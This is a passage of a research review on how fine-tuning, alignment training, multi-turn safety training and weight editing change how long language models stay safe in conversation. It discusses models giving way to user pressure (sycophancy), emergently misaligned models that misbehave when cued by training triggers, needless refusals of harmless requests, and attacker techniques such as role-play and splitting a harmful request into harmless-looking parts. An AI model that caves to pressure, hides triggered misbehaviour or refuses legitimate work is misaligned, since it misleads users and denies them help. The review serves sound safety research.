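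Fine-tuned models with the same misalignment score can behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions from the original research. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20. Fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset gave an average score of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

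A safe-turn test that uses only harmful requests could miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw little effect on a standard set of harmful requests, because the change was in the answers to harmless questions. If 27% of replies were misaligned and each reply were independent, about 21% of harmless conversations would get through five turns without a misaligned reply. Real replies aren't independent, and researchers choose the test questions to bring out the behaviour, so this figure is an illustration of the possible scale, not a forecast.

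A conversation might also trigger misalignment that a first reply doesn't show. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in which models passed the standard tests after a repair but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues from their training. A user could supply such a cue at turn 4. No one seems to have published a multi-turn test of emergently misaligned models yet, but the EMERGE paper lists one as a possible extension.

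### From one reply to a whole conversation

Most of this evidence shows that a changed model is less safe when responding to a single prompt. Whether it also stays safe for fewer turns depends on how likely it is to fail at each later turn if it has been safe until then.

If fine-tuning makes a model less safe at the first turn and doesn't reduce the hazard at any later turn, the survival curve is lower at every turn and the mean number of safe turns drops. Lower hazards at later turns can let the fine-tuned model catch up with the original.

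How far they would have to fall depends on how long the conversation is. In the table below, fine-tuning lowers starting safety from 95% to 75%, and the hazard is constant after the first turn.

| Model | Starting safety | Later hazard | Mean safe turns within 5 | Mean safe turns within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 10% | 3.89 | 6.19 |
| Fine-tuned | 75% | 10% | 3.07 | 4.88 |
| Fine-tuned | 75% | 5% | 3.39 | 6.02 |
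| Fine-tuned | 75% | 2% | 3.60 | 6.86 |

Within five turns, the fine-tuned model can't match the original model's mean number of safe turns. Even if it never failed after the first turn, its mean would be 0.75 × 5, or 3.75. Within ten turns, the two means would be equal if the fine-tuned model's later hazard fell to about 4.4%. So a drop in starting safety is enough to predict fewer safe turns when the drop is large and the conversation is short, but not when the drop is small or the conversation is long.

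Comparisons between unrelated models give mixed support for the assumption that later hazards don't fall. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, models with more unsafe first replies generally also failed more often after a safe start. But *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) found two models that were almost equally safe at first but far apart in safety by the end. The study used 466 questions that a patient might ask, and GPT-4o-mini wrote three follow-up messages to each, adapting them to the replies.

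| Unsafe replies | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

These per-turn rates aren't hazards, but they bound the survival curves. At least 78.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's conversations contained an unsafe reply. Claude's share can't exceed 74.7%, the sum of its four rates, and is probably much lower because the same conversations tend to fail repeatedly. Claude therefore kept more conversations safe throughout, although the difference at the first turn could be due to chance.

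One possible reason is that fine-tuning weakens a model's habit of becoming more cautious as the conversation grows, without affecting its first refusal. Claude seems to have this habit, since it pointed out the user's manipulation in 0.9% of first replies and 38.8% of fourth replies.

A fall in the later hazard doesn't always mean that conversations stay safe longer, because a model that fails the hard requests at the first turn has only easy ones left. Suppose 40 of 100 requests are hard to refuse. The original model refuses all 100 at the first turn, then complies with half of the remaining hard ones at each later turn, so 80 conversations are still safe after the second turn and 70 after the third. The fine-tuned model complies with all 40 hard requests at the first turn and refuses the other 60 throughout. Its later hazard is zero, compared with the original's 20% at the second turn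 and 12.5% at the third, but no conversation stays safe longer, and the mean number of safe turns out of three falls from 2.5 to 1.8.

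## Alignment training and safety training on whole conversations

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals as a side effect. The general alignment training that turns a base model into an instruct model is meant to make it helpful, honest and safe, but it doesn't reliably keep conversations safe for longer, and it may make some models quicker to give way when a user disagrees. Safety training on whole conversations works better, and one team has measured the gain with survival curves.

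### Base and instruct models under disagreement

Hong and colleagues compared six base models with their instruct versions in SYCON-Bench's five-turn conversations. In the debate test, they gave each model one side of a controversial question to defend. The user then disagreed four times, using the same message each time, and asked for the model's thoughts in about 250 words. The user never gave a reason, so a model that changed sides wasn't responding to a good argument.

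The table shows how often a model that held its side in the first reply of a debate still held it in the second.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.94% | 45.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.00% | 98.99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.43% | 14.52% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 100.00% | 97.85% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 89.06% | 100.00% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.67% | 86.31% |

The base version kept its position more often than the aligned version in five of the six pairs, and Hong and colleagues conclude that alignment training amplifies sycophancy. But the gap is large only for the two smallest models. It is less than six points in three other pairs, and for Qwen-2.5-72B the aligned version kept its position more often.

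The two versions of a model also weren't judged on the same debates, because each was judged only on those where it took its assigned side at the start. The base version of Qwen-2.5-72B seems to have done so in only 64 of the 100 debates, since 57 out of 64 is the only way to get its 89.06% from 100 or fewer debates. Likewise, the 14.52% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct must be nine out of 62.

Base models aren't built for conversation, and the way Hong and colleagues got them to converse further weakens the comparison with instruct models. They used URIAL, which puts instructions and worked examples before the conversation without changing the model's weights. In the debate test, one example showed an assistant refusing a request for pornography, and another showed it correcting a user's false assumption about watermelons. The instruct models received a short instruction without these examples.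 A base model may have kept to its side of the debate partly because it was continuing a document in which the assistant stands firm.

The base models also tended to repeat the same output from the second turn to the fifth, so Hong and colleagues didn't calculate a Turn of Flip (the average number of turns before a change of stance) for them in this test. A model that repeats its last answer will appear to hold its stance. The judge could also label a reply "neutral", so an instruct model could fail by moving to a balanced view without adopting the user's.

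Two other tests do give a Turn of Flip for both versions. In one, the user makes a request that assumes a stereotype, then defends the stereotype. In the other, the user asks a question that contains a false premise, then keeps insisting that the premise is true.

| Model | Stereotypes, base | Stereotypes, instruct | False premises, base | False premises, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 1.93 |
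| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.41 | 1.14 | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1.77 | 1.32 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.53 | 0.85 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| Llama 70B (3.1 base, 3.3 instruct) | 1.99 | 1.39 | 2.40 | 1.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.17 | 2.36 | 1.51 | 1.86 |

Base models last longer against stereotypes in five pairs, and instruct models last longer against false premises in four. The stereotype test is closer to safety, but much of the difference there may arise before the user applies any pressure. A Turn of Flip of 0.72 means that at least 28% of conversations failed at the first reply. In one example, the user says that male psychics tend to be aggressive and asks how to help a friend who struggles to work with them. A model that offers advice without challenging the stereotype fails, and instruct models are trained to offer advice. The base models, meanwhile, had seen a worked example in which the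 assistant defends hydroelectric power to a user who doubts it.

Further training can also make a model resist for longer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the same base model, but R1 had extensive training in step-by-step reasoning. R1 scored higher on all three tests, with 4.85 against 4.16 in debates, 2.72 against 1.99 on stereotypes and 3.21 against 2.88 on false premises. So "alignment training" is too broad a category to have a single effect on how long a model resists.

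A model can also hold a stance consistently without being safe. For example, a base model with no refusal training may answer a dangerous request at once and keep answering. By design, the debate comparison counts only conversations that began well, so it doesn't measure starting safety, which is what refusal training most directly improves.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to make models hold their answers for longer by changing the reward. They borrowed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research that encourages honest answers when nobody can check them. For each question, the model writes 64 responses. Each contains an answer and a prediction of how many people would give each answer. The reward for a response with answer *k* is

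$$r=\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the share of the 64 responses that gave answer *k*, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, and $y_j$ is this response's own prediction for answer *j*. The first term is higher for answers that are more common than the group predicted, and the second is higher for more accurate predictions.

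Suppose 48 of the 64 responses say "false" and the other 16 say "true", and each gives 60% as the predicted share for "false". The first term is log(0.75/0.60), or 0.22, for "false" and log(0.25/0.40), or −0.47, for "true". The training program doesn't need to be given the correct answer.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large group, a response that copies the user's opinion earns less on average than one that reports the model's own view. The proof assumes that responses predict the group's answers as well as their information allows, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reduce sycophancy.

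The method was tested on five instruct models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. The test used a version of SYCON-Bench rewritten to make the model choose between two answers at every turn, so the results can't be compared with those of Hong and colleagues. The test set had 200 conversations: 40 debates, 80 about stereotypes and 80 with false premises.

| Model | Turn of Flip, before → after | False premises only | Conversations with unreadable answers |
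|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.78 → 3.56 | 2.29 → 2.89 | 50 → 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.37 → 2.65 | 1.59 → 1.71 | 14 → 12 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.10 → 4.14 | 2.80 → 2.96 | 26 → 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.52 → 3.70 | 2.96 → 2.76 | 2 → 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.19 → 3.81 | 2.25 → 2.54 | 6 → 1 |

The overall Turn of Flip rose in all five models, but the increases for Llama and Qwen weren't statistically significant. Each model had only one training run.

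Better formatting explains some of the gain, because the test counted an unreadable answer as a failure. SmolLM3 gained 157 turns over the 200 conversations. If each of the 30 conversations that became readable went from zero safe turns to five, they would account for 150 of those turns. The same rough calculation gives at most 125 of 208 turns for Phi-3 and 25 of 124 for Gemma, so formatting can't explain the whole gain for those two models.

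Most of the gain for Phi-3 and Gemma came from the debates, where a model can get full marks just by repeating its first answer. In the stereotype test, the expected answer is always "false". Only the false-premise questions have a right answer that varies, and none of the five models improved significantly on those, as measured by Turn of Flip. The training may have taught the models to stop changing their answers without making them better at judging when to change.

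Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3 with six different mixtures of rewards, and all six raised the Turn of Flip. One mixture rewarded only the predictions and ignored the answer, yet it added 0.54 turns, compared with 0.79 for the full truth serum and 0.67 for a reward based on correct answers. So the truth serum may not have produced most of the effect. Every version penalised unreadable output and trained on histories in which the assistant never changed its answer, and either feature might have helped.

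The same experiments also show why consistency is a risky training target. When the reward used only the first term of the formula, the model learned to give the same answer to almost every question in a true-or-false set. The share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 24% to zero, but accuracy without pressure fell from 94% to 49%.

### SaFeR-Steer's survival curves

Hu and colleagues trained directly for safety with a three-stage method called SaFeR-Steer. They started from the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open family of models that take images and text as input.

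In the first, language models expand single questions about images into scripts of up to ten user messages. Some scripts are harmless, some disguise a harmful aim and some are open attacks. The researchers keep an attack script only if it works against a fixed target model.

In the second stage, one model plays the user and rewrites each scripted message to fit the conversation so far. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, plays the assistant. The researchers keep a conversation only if every reply meets a safety threshold and the replies are helpful on average. They fine-tune the small model on 12,934 of these conversations.

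The third stage is reinforcement learning on another 2,000 conversations. A "tutor" model scores each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, then writes the next attack in response to it. If $r_t$ is the combined score at turn *t*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward for a conversation of *T* turns is

$$R=\lambda\min_t r_t+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

where λ sets the weight of the worst reply. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a model scores 0.9 on three replies and 0.1 on a fourth. The average is 0.7, but the reward is only 0.4. A model that scored 0.7 on every reply would earn 0.7. The training program generates five versions of each conversation and makes the replies in the better ones more likely. It gives every reply in a conversation the same credit, so a good refusal at turn 2 can lose probability because of a bad answer at turn 6.

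The test used 3,227 new conversations, averaging 6.34 turns. As before, a conversation failed at the first reply that scored below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the results are averages over five groups of conversations.

| Model | Safe through turn 8 | Any failure | Failure at last reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 5.98% | 82.06% | 55.65% |
| 3B, trained | 67.66% | 32.18% | 2.55% |
| 7B, original | 12.91% | 67.85% | 44.31% |
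| 7B, trained | 71.22% | 28.21% | 3.37% |

The first column comes from the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For the 3B model, its values are equivalent to a constant hazard of about 30% per turn before training and 5% after. Training raised survival at turn 10 from 4% to 71%. These figures appear to be for the 7B model, because the 3B model's survival after training was already below 71% at turn 8.

Training seems to have removed most of the late failures and left some early ones, although Hu and colleagues say that it moves failures to later turns. Their Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for conversations that end early, and the correction is large only when many failures come after the short conversations have finished. For the original 7B model, 32% of conversations had no failure, but the estimated share without a failure by turn 8 is only 13%, so late failures must have been common. For the trained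 model, the two figures are nearly equal, at 71.8% and 71.2%. Just over half of the test scripts end by turn 6, so the trained model can have had very few first failures after that. The low rate of failure at the last reply is also consistent with few late failures.

Some of the remaining failures weren't harmful. Under the judge's instructions, a bare refusal scores 0 and a plain "no" scores 1, and both count as failures. When Hu and colleagues counted only scores below 0 as failures, survival at turn 10 rose from 9% to 80%. By that standard, the benefit of training is slightly larger.

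The automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, matched human readers' pass-or-fail verdicts in 89% of 200 cases, close to the 91% agreement between the humans. But the training and test conversations came from the same pipeline, so a trained model could have learned the style of the attacks. A test on SafeMT, another team's benchmark, is therefore better evidence of how a model would behave with new users, though it covered only the 3B model.

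| Length of conversation | Attack success, original | Attack success, trained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 25.55% | 6.15% | 76% |
| 4 turns | 41.85% | 16.65% | 60% |
| 6 turns | 38.40% | 17.65% | 54% |
| 8 turns | 33.50% | 20.75% | 38% |

The trained model is safer at every length, but its advantage shrinks as the conversations get longer, even though its training conversations averaged six or seven turns. Each row is a separate set of conversations, so the attacks may differ in difficulty as well as length. Still, the trained model no longer looks especially strong in late turns when the attacks are unfamiliar.

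Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered for the 3B model. A conversation passed if its replies averaged at least 2.8 for safety. The original model's pass rate was 12.6%. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised it to 41.6%, and the full method raised it to 55.5%. With fixed attack scripts instead of the adaptive tutor, the rate was still 51.1%, but reinforcement learning without the supervised stage reached only 24.5%. Most of the gain evidently came from training on good examples of whole conversations, and the tutor's ability to adapt added a little more.

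### Crediting a reply for how the conversation ends

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a chat model against each other, using only text. They first fine-tuned the attacker on conversations in which it wrote out a plan before each question. It learned to split a request into harmless-looking parts, play a role such as a police officer, or ask for the opposite of what it wanted. In each of three rounds, the two models then talked for up to five turns about each of 600 harmful goals, and the researchers updated both models on the results. Each round's training data also included 1,000 harmless prompts.

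MTSA assigns credit to individual replies. At some turn, the program takes two possible replies to the same history, *y* and *y′*, and lets the conversation run to its end from each. A reward model scores the two endings, *R* and *R′*, for both safety and helpfulness. Training then minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2$$

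where π is the probability that the old or new version of the model gives to a reply, and η controls how far it can move. If *y* leads to an ending worth 0.8 and *y′* to one worth 0.2, and η is 1, the loss is zero when the odds of *y* over *y′* have grown by a factor of $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8.

Training can therefore make a reply at turn 2 less likely because of what it led to at turn 5, even if the reply looked harmless when the model wrote it. This is a sensible way to train against gradual attacks, but the estimate of a reply's effect is noisy because how the conversation ends also depends on what the attacker happened to ask next.

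| Test (unsafe results) | Zephyr-7B, original | Zephyr-7B, trained | Llama-2-7B-Chat, original | Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's own final attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| CoSafe (conversations) | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| BeaverTails (single requests) | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |

The first row may overstate the method's benefit, since the models had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. Guo and colleagues therefore also tested two multi-turn attacks that weren't part of the training. Against Zephyr, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and RedQueen's fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. Scores on a general test of conversation hardly changed.

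The success rates don't show when the first unsafe reply came. Guo and colleagues plot average toxicity by turn, and it is lower for the trained model at all five turns. This could reflect better starting safety, a lower hazard later on, or both. When they let the attacker continue for eight turns, the toxicity it drew out peaked at turn 3 and had dropped well below its first-turn level by turn 7, so resisting this attacker is weak evidence that a model would stay safe with a patient user at turn 20.

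### Does single-turn safety training carry over?

Hu and colleagues argue that safety learned from single exchanges largely fails in conversation. They compared their models with others that had the same starting point but trained on single exchanges. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Training | Passed single-turn tests | Passed multi-turn tests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 56.2% | 24.7% |
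| TIS (single exchanges) | 82.5% | 36.7% |
| SPA-VL (single exchanges) | 77.1% | 37.3% |
| SaFeR-VLM (single exchanges) | 74.5% | 55.2% |
| Supervised stage of SaFeR-Steer | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| Full SaFeR-Steer | 87.9% | 64.9% |

The two columns use different questions and different pass marks, so it's fairer to compare each method with the original model within the second column than to compare scores across columns. By that measure, all three single-exchange methods helped. SaFeR-VLM added 30 points, more than supervised training on whole conversations did, although it had the lowest single-turn score of the three. Hu and colleagues call TIS's 46-point drop from the first column to the second a collapse, but the original model also drops by 32 points.

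A test on the 3B model gives Hu and colleagues stronger support because it applied the same two training methods to single exchanges and to whole conversations. Supervised fine-tuning on single exchanges raised the multi-turn pass rate from 12.6% to 21.8%, but adding reinforcement learning lowered it to 17.1%. With whole conversations, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 41.6%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 55.5%. The conversational data had an unfair advantage, however, because it resembled the test.

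The text-only results also show that protection from single-turn training carries over only partly to multi-turn attacks. Guo and colleagues compared MTSA with MART, an earlier method that pits an attacker against a model in single exchanges. Three rounds of MART cut the multi-turn attacker's success rate by 26 points for Zephyr and 14 for Llama 2, about half the reductions of 51 and 26.5 points that MTSA achieved. Circuit breakers, which had looked strong against single prompts, gave only a modest benefit against Crescendo.

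A rival explanation is that users in multi-turn tests are better attackers, because they have several attempts, can disguise what they want, and can build on what the model has already said. If so, a single prompt with the same content might work equally well. Hu and colleagues concede that their multi-turn drop reflects both longer conversations and stronger attacks. Microsoft's experiments on Crescendo support the rival explanation, since the attack generally still worked when the researchers pasted the whole conversation into one message.

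To separate the two explanations, researchers could take conversations that defeat a model with single-turn safety training and resend each one as a single message. If the model refused the pasted version, the division into turns would be part of the problem. If it failed just as often, the attack's content would be the problem, and adding pasted transcripts to single-turn training might fix much of it. Training on whole conversations also seems to help with single requests, so developers needn't give up safety on the first reply to get it later. SaFeR-Steer raised the 7B model's single-turn pass rate by 32 points, and MTSA roughly halved unsafe answers on BeaverTails.

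### Successive models from one developer

A developer's new model may differ from its previous one in size, original training data and safety training all at once, so comparing the two can show whether conversations became safer but rarely why. The size of a gain can also be unclear. For example, OpenAI's 50% improvement for long conversations about suicide and self-harm could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

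Comparing the old and new models on single requests isn't enough, as the mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 showed. If developers published the number of first failures at each turn for both models, readers could draw the two survival curves and see where they differ.

### The cost in needless refusals

A model that refused everything would have a perfect safe-turn count. Both conversational training methods reward usefulness along with safety to discourage such blanket refusal, but it's unclear how well this works.

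Guo and colleagues tested for needless refusals with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as questions that use violent words in an innocent sense. They write that the trained model's needless refusals rose by 5.62%, but the XSTest scores in their results table improved, from 0.283 to 0.231 for Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 for Llama 2 (lower is better). The two measures may differ in how they count partial refusals, but Guo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

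Even a small rise in the refusal rate could add up over a conversation. If training added 5.62 percentage points at every turn and the turns were independent, about a quarter of five-turn conversations would contain at least one extra refusal. The real rate is probably much lower, because ordinary conversations contain few prompts like those in XSTest. The extra refusals would mostly affect people whose work or problems sound dangerous, such as nurses, security staff and crime writers.

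Hu and colleagues report that helpfulness rose along with safety, from 27.1% to 70.3% in multi-turn tests of the 3B model. However, they told the judge not to mark down correct refusals. Most of the test conversations lead towards something harmful, so a model can earn a high helpfulness score largely by refusing well. The score doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless users.

One of the paper's examples is a borderline case. The user shares a picture of a hooded figure in front of computer code and asks what methods such a character would commonly use to break into a database. The original model lists types of attack that are covered in introductory security courses. The trained model declines to give methods and mentions only general weaknesses, such as poor passwords and outdated software. Two turns later, the user asks for an outline of the whole break-in, which makes the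 early refusal look wise in hindsight, but a student might have asked the same first question and stopped there.

Researchers could measure needless refusals with the same survival analysis. They would run harmless conversations on sensitive subjects through the model before and after safety training and record the turn of the first refusal. If safety training kept the model safe for more turns in harmful conversations and didn't make it refuse harmless ones sooner or more often, the model would have become better at telling the two apart. If it also refused harmless ones sooner or more often, some of the extra safe turns would have come from refusing more of everything.

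## Editing weights and steering activations

Training on whole conversations takes thousands of examples and can alter every weight in a model. Editing and steering need less data and compute. An editor can change a few weight matrices in minutes to replace a learned fact, or to strengthen or weaken a direction that affects refusals. A factual edit isn't meant to affect safety, so any change in the safe-turn count is a side effect. Safety edits and steering methods are meant to raise the count, so the size of the increase matters, as does anything the model loses as a result.

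### How a factual edit works

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022. It changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer. They treat the layer as a lookup table in which the first matrix turns the vector at a token into a key, and the second matrix, *W*, turns the key into a value that the layer adds to the residual stream.

Suppose a researcher wants a model to believe that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore, an example from Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. The researcher runs the model on "Malaysia" in many contexts and averages the keys at its last token to get $k^*$. Gradient descent then finds a value $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Singapore". Finally, ROME replaces *W* with

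$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

where *C* records how strongly keys from a sample of ordinary text use each direction. Given $k^*$, the new matrix returns exactly $v^*$. Given any other key *k*, its output moves by

$$(\hat W-W)k=\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}\,(v^*-Wk^*)$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that also reaches *k*. For example, if $k^*$ were (1, 1) and *C* were the identity matrix, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each receive half of the change meant for Malaysia. If ordinary text used the first coordinate more, so that *C* had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, (1, 0) would receive only 20% of the change and (0, 1) would receive 80%. ROME therefore protects common text at the expense of rare text. Harmful requests and refusals may well be rare in the sample, and then the formula would do little to protect them.

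MEMIT, the successor to ROME, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With the new keys as the columns of a matrix *K* and their target values as the columns of *M*, it adds to each layer's *W*

$$\Delta=(M-WK)\,K^{\top}(C+KK^{\top})^{-1}$$

AlphaEdit adds a projection to this calculation, which removes the parts of the update that would act on the keys it wants to preserve.

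Damage can build up over successive edits. In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the norm of the edited matrices more than tenfold, and that AlphaEdit doubled it. Matrices with larger norms add larger vectors to the residual stream, so the edited layers can outweigh information from the rest of the network. The methods also overfit. The unedited model gave facts from its original training an average probability of 49%, while edited facts reached 75% to 99%, depending on the method.

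Gupta and colleagues developed ENCORE, which stops gradient descent as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one and limits the growth of the matrices. ENCORE made 10,000 edits without lowering the model's average score on six general tests, compared with about 3,000 for AlphaEdit, but none of the tests measured safety. If layers that grow too large can overwhelm factual knowledge, they might also overwhelm a refusal signal from elsewhere in the network, and limiting their growth might then protect refusals too.

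### Why a local change can have distant effects

ROME's formula shows that an edit leaks to other keys, but not how this affects the model's knowledge. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a small model with made-up facts. They arranged the same 2,048 entities in three rings, in a different order on each. Each fact stated which entity was one to four steps from another, in a given direction, on one of the rings. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks between entities linked by these facts. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, and its internal vectors for the entities also formed rings.

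The researchers then used ROME to replace a correct fact with a false one whose answer was one to four steps from the correct one. They used a second ring as the facts for ROME to protect, and kept the third ring out of the procedure.

| Distance of the false answer from the true one | Fall in recall on the protected ring |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.9 points |
| 2 steps | 66.7 points |
| 3 steps | 75.5 points |
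| 4 steps | 75.4 points |

The third ring fell by about as much, 76.1 points at three steps. Even correcting one of the model's own mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points on average.

To measure the damage to the internal vectors, Nishi and colleagues recorded the distance between every pair of entities before the edit ($D_0$) and after it ($D_1$), and calculated

$$R=\frac{\lVert D_1-D_0\rVert_F}{\lVert D_0\rVert_F}$$

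where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. On average, a false answer two steps away distorted the distances about 12 times as much as one a single step away. Among the corrective edits, *R* accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. The researchers call the effect representation shattering. Their explanation is that a network stores many facts in overlapping directions, so bending the arrangement to fit one new fact also moves facts that have nothing to do with it.

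They regard this as good evidence, though not proof, that the distortion causes the loss of accuracy. ROME's formula allows a simpler explanation, which is that both could result from the size of the edit. A more distant answer probably requires a larger $v^*-Wk^*$, and the change in the output for every other key scales with that vector.

A single edit is also more dangerous in the small model than in a large one, because the small model had to fit its 2,048 entities into vectors of only 24 dimensions, and large models have far more room. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 36 false statements about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B Instruct, such as that August comes eight months after January. The ring formed by the model's vectors for the months became more distorted as the false answers moved further from the truth, and scores on a general reasoning test fell gradually.

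None of these experiments involved refusals. But if a refusal direction overlaps with the representations of facts that an edit disturbs, the edit could weaken or rotate that direction, and a probe trained on the original model might then give wrong readings on the edited one. In the tipping-point theory, an edit that moved the basins would also shift *n\**.

### Safety tests of edited models

The evidence on factual edits and safety comes mainly from two research groups in 2024. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, took facts from a standard collection of false statements and inserted them one after another. They tested safety with TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, 940 statements that the model has to classify as hateful or not. These are their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat and ROME:

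| Number of edits | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 14.7% | 29.1% | 48.7% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 4.1% | 25.0% | 49.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 29.7% | 51.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a few dozen edits can compromise safety, even in an aligned model. But after 20 edits, the model's scores had fallen by only nine questions on TruthfulQA and about 29 on ToxiGen, and by 50 edits it had also lost much of its general knowledge. A model that knows less will recognise fewer misconceptions, so the lower scores don't clearly show a loss of safety.

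After 100 edits, the model could hardly answer questions, yet its safety scores were almost back to normal. Li and colleagues suspect that the edits had wrecked the model's knowledge, and their ToxiGen results for other broken models support this. Many of those scores are exactly 43.3% or 56.7%, which add up to 100%, and a model would get one or the other by giving every statement the same label. The higher score is above the unedited chat model's, so a broken model can appear safer than the original.

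The damage also depends on the method. After 1,000 edits with MEND, which uses a trained network to calculate each edit, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 47.3% on general knowledge, 29.5% on TruthfulQA and 50.6% on ToxiGen, all close to its original scores. By contrast, after ten edits with a method that alters individual neurons, the base version produced fragments such as "in the English in the English". Li and colleagues also made 10,000 edits to several models with ROME, MEMIT and a related method, after which the models answered any input with an empty string or random characters.

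A model that returned only empty strings would never produce a harmful reply, so a naive count would give it a perfect survival curve. Partial collapse is harder to spot. Suppose that, of 100 conversations with an edited model, 60 turn into gibberish at the second turn and ten of the other 40 later produce a harmful reply. The any-turn failure rate of 10% looks excellent, but a quarter of the conversations that stayed readable became unsafe. Testers should therefore record the first unreadable reply as a separate kind of ending, and ask the edited model harmless questions at the same turns to check that it can still answer.

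Neither TruthfulQA nor ToxiGen contains harmful requests, so these scores are weak evidence about refusals. Hazra and colleagues (2024) used a more relevant test, NicheHazardQA, a set of 388 unethical questions on subjects such as hate speech, propaganda and cruelty. According to *SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024), Hazra and colleagues observed that updating a model's knowledge can introduce hidden harms. Because of this risk, Banerjee and colleagues tested their own safety method on an edited model, but they used only one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and one editing method, ROME.

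Both groups used methods that damage models after relatively few edits, and neither tested ENCORE, so their results can't be assumed to apply to newer methods. The results also don't show how an edited model behaves at turn 5. Because an edit affects every turn of a conversation, it could lower the safe-turn count by more than we would expect from testing only first replies.

### A safety patch for fine-tuned models

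Developers can also edit a model specifically to make it safer. A company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model often doesn't know how it was trained and can't afford to repeat its safety training. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) offer such companies a patch that requires no training. They extract the patch once from the original instruct model, and companies can then apply it to any fine-tuned version of that model.

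In the variant they feature most, they run the instruct model on harmful and harmless prompts, subtract the average activations at each layer and scale the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction *v* for every layer. They then change the matrices through which that layer writes to the residual stream:

$$W'=W+\lambda\,v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

This patch resembles the edit that stops a layer from writing along a refusal direction, but with the sign reversed. A patched layer writes 1 + λ times as much along *v* as before. With λ at 0.2, the setting for the small models, an output of 2.0 along *v* becomes 2.4, and −0.5 becomes −0.6. The patch amplifies whatever safety signal survived fine-tuning, so it probably can't restore one that has disappeared.

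Han and Takahashi tested the patch on fine-tuned versions of four models, most of them from public repositories, using 15 benchmarks. They used about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to extract directions and the rest for testing. Each cell below gives the score of the original instruct model, then the average for the fine-tuned versions before and after the patch. Higher scores are better in every column.

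| Model | Resists harmful requests | Resists cyber misuse | Accepts harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 versions) | 55.8 / 50.9 / 59.3 | 61.0 / 56.1 / 59.1 | 27.4 / 30.0 / 27.9 | 16.9 / 7.3 / 7.3 |
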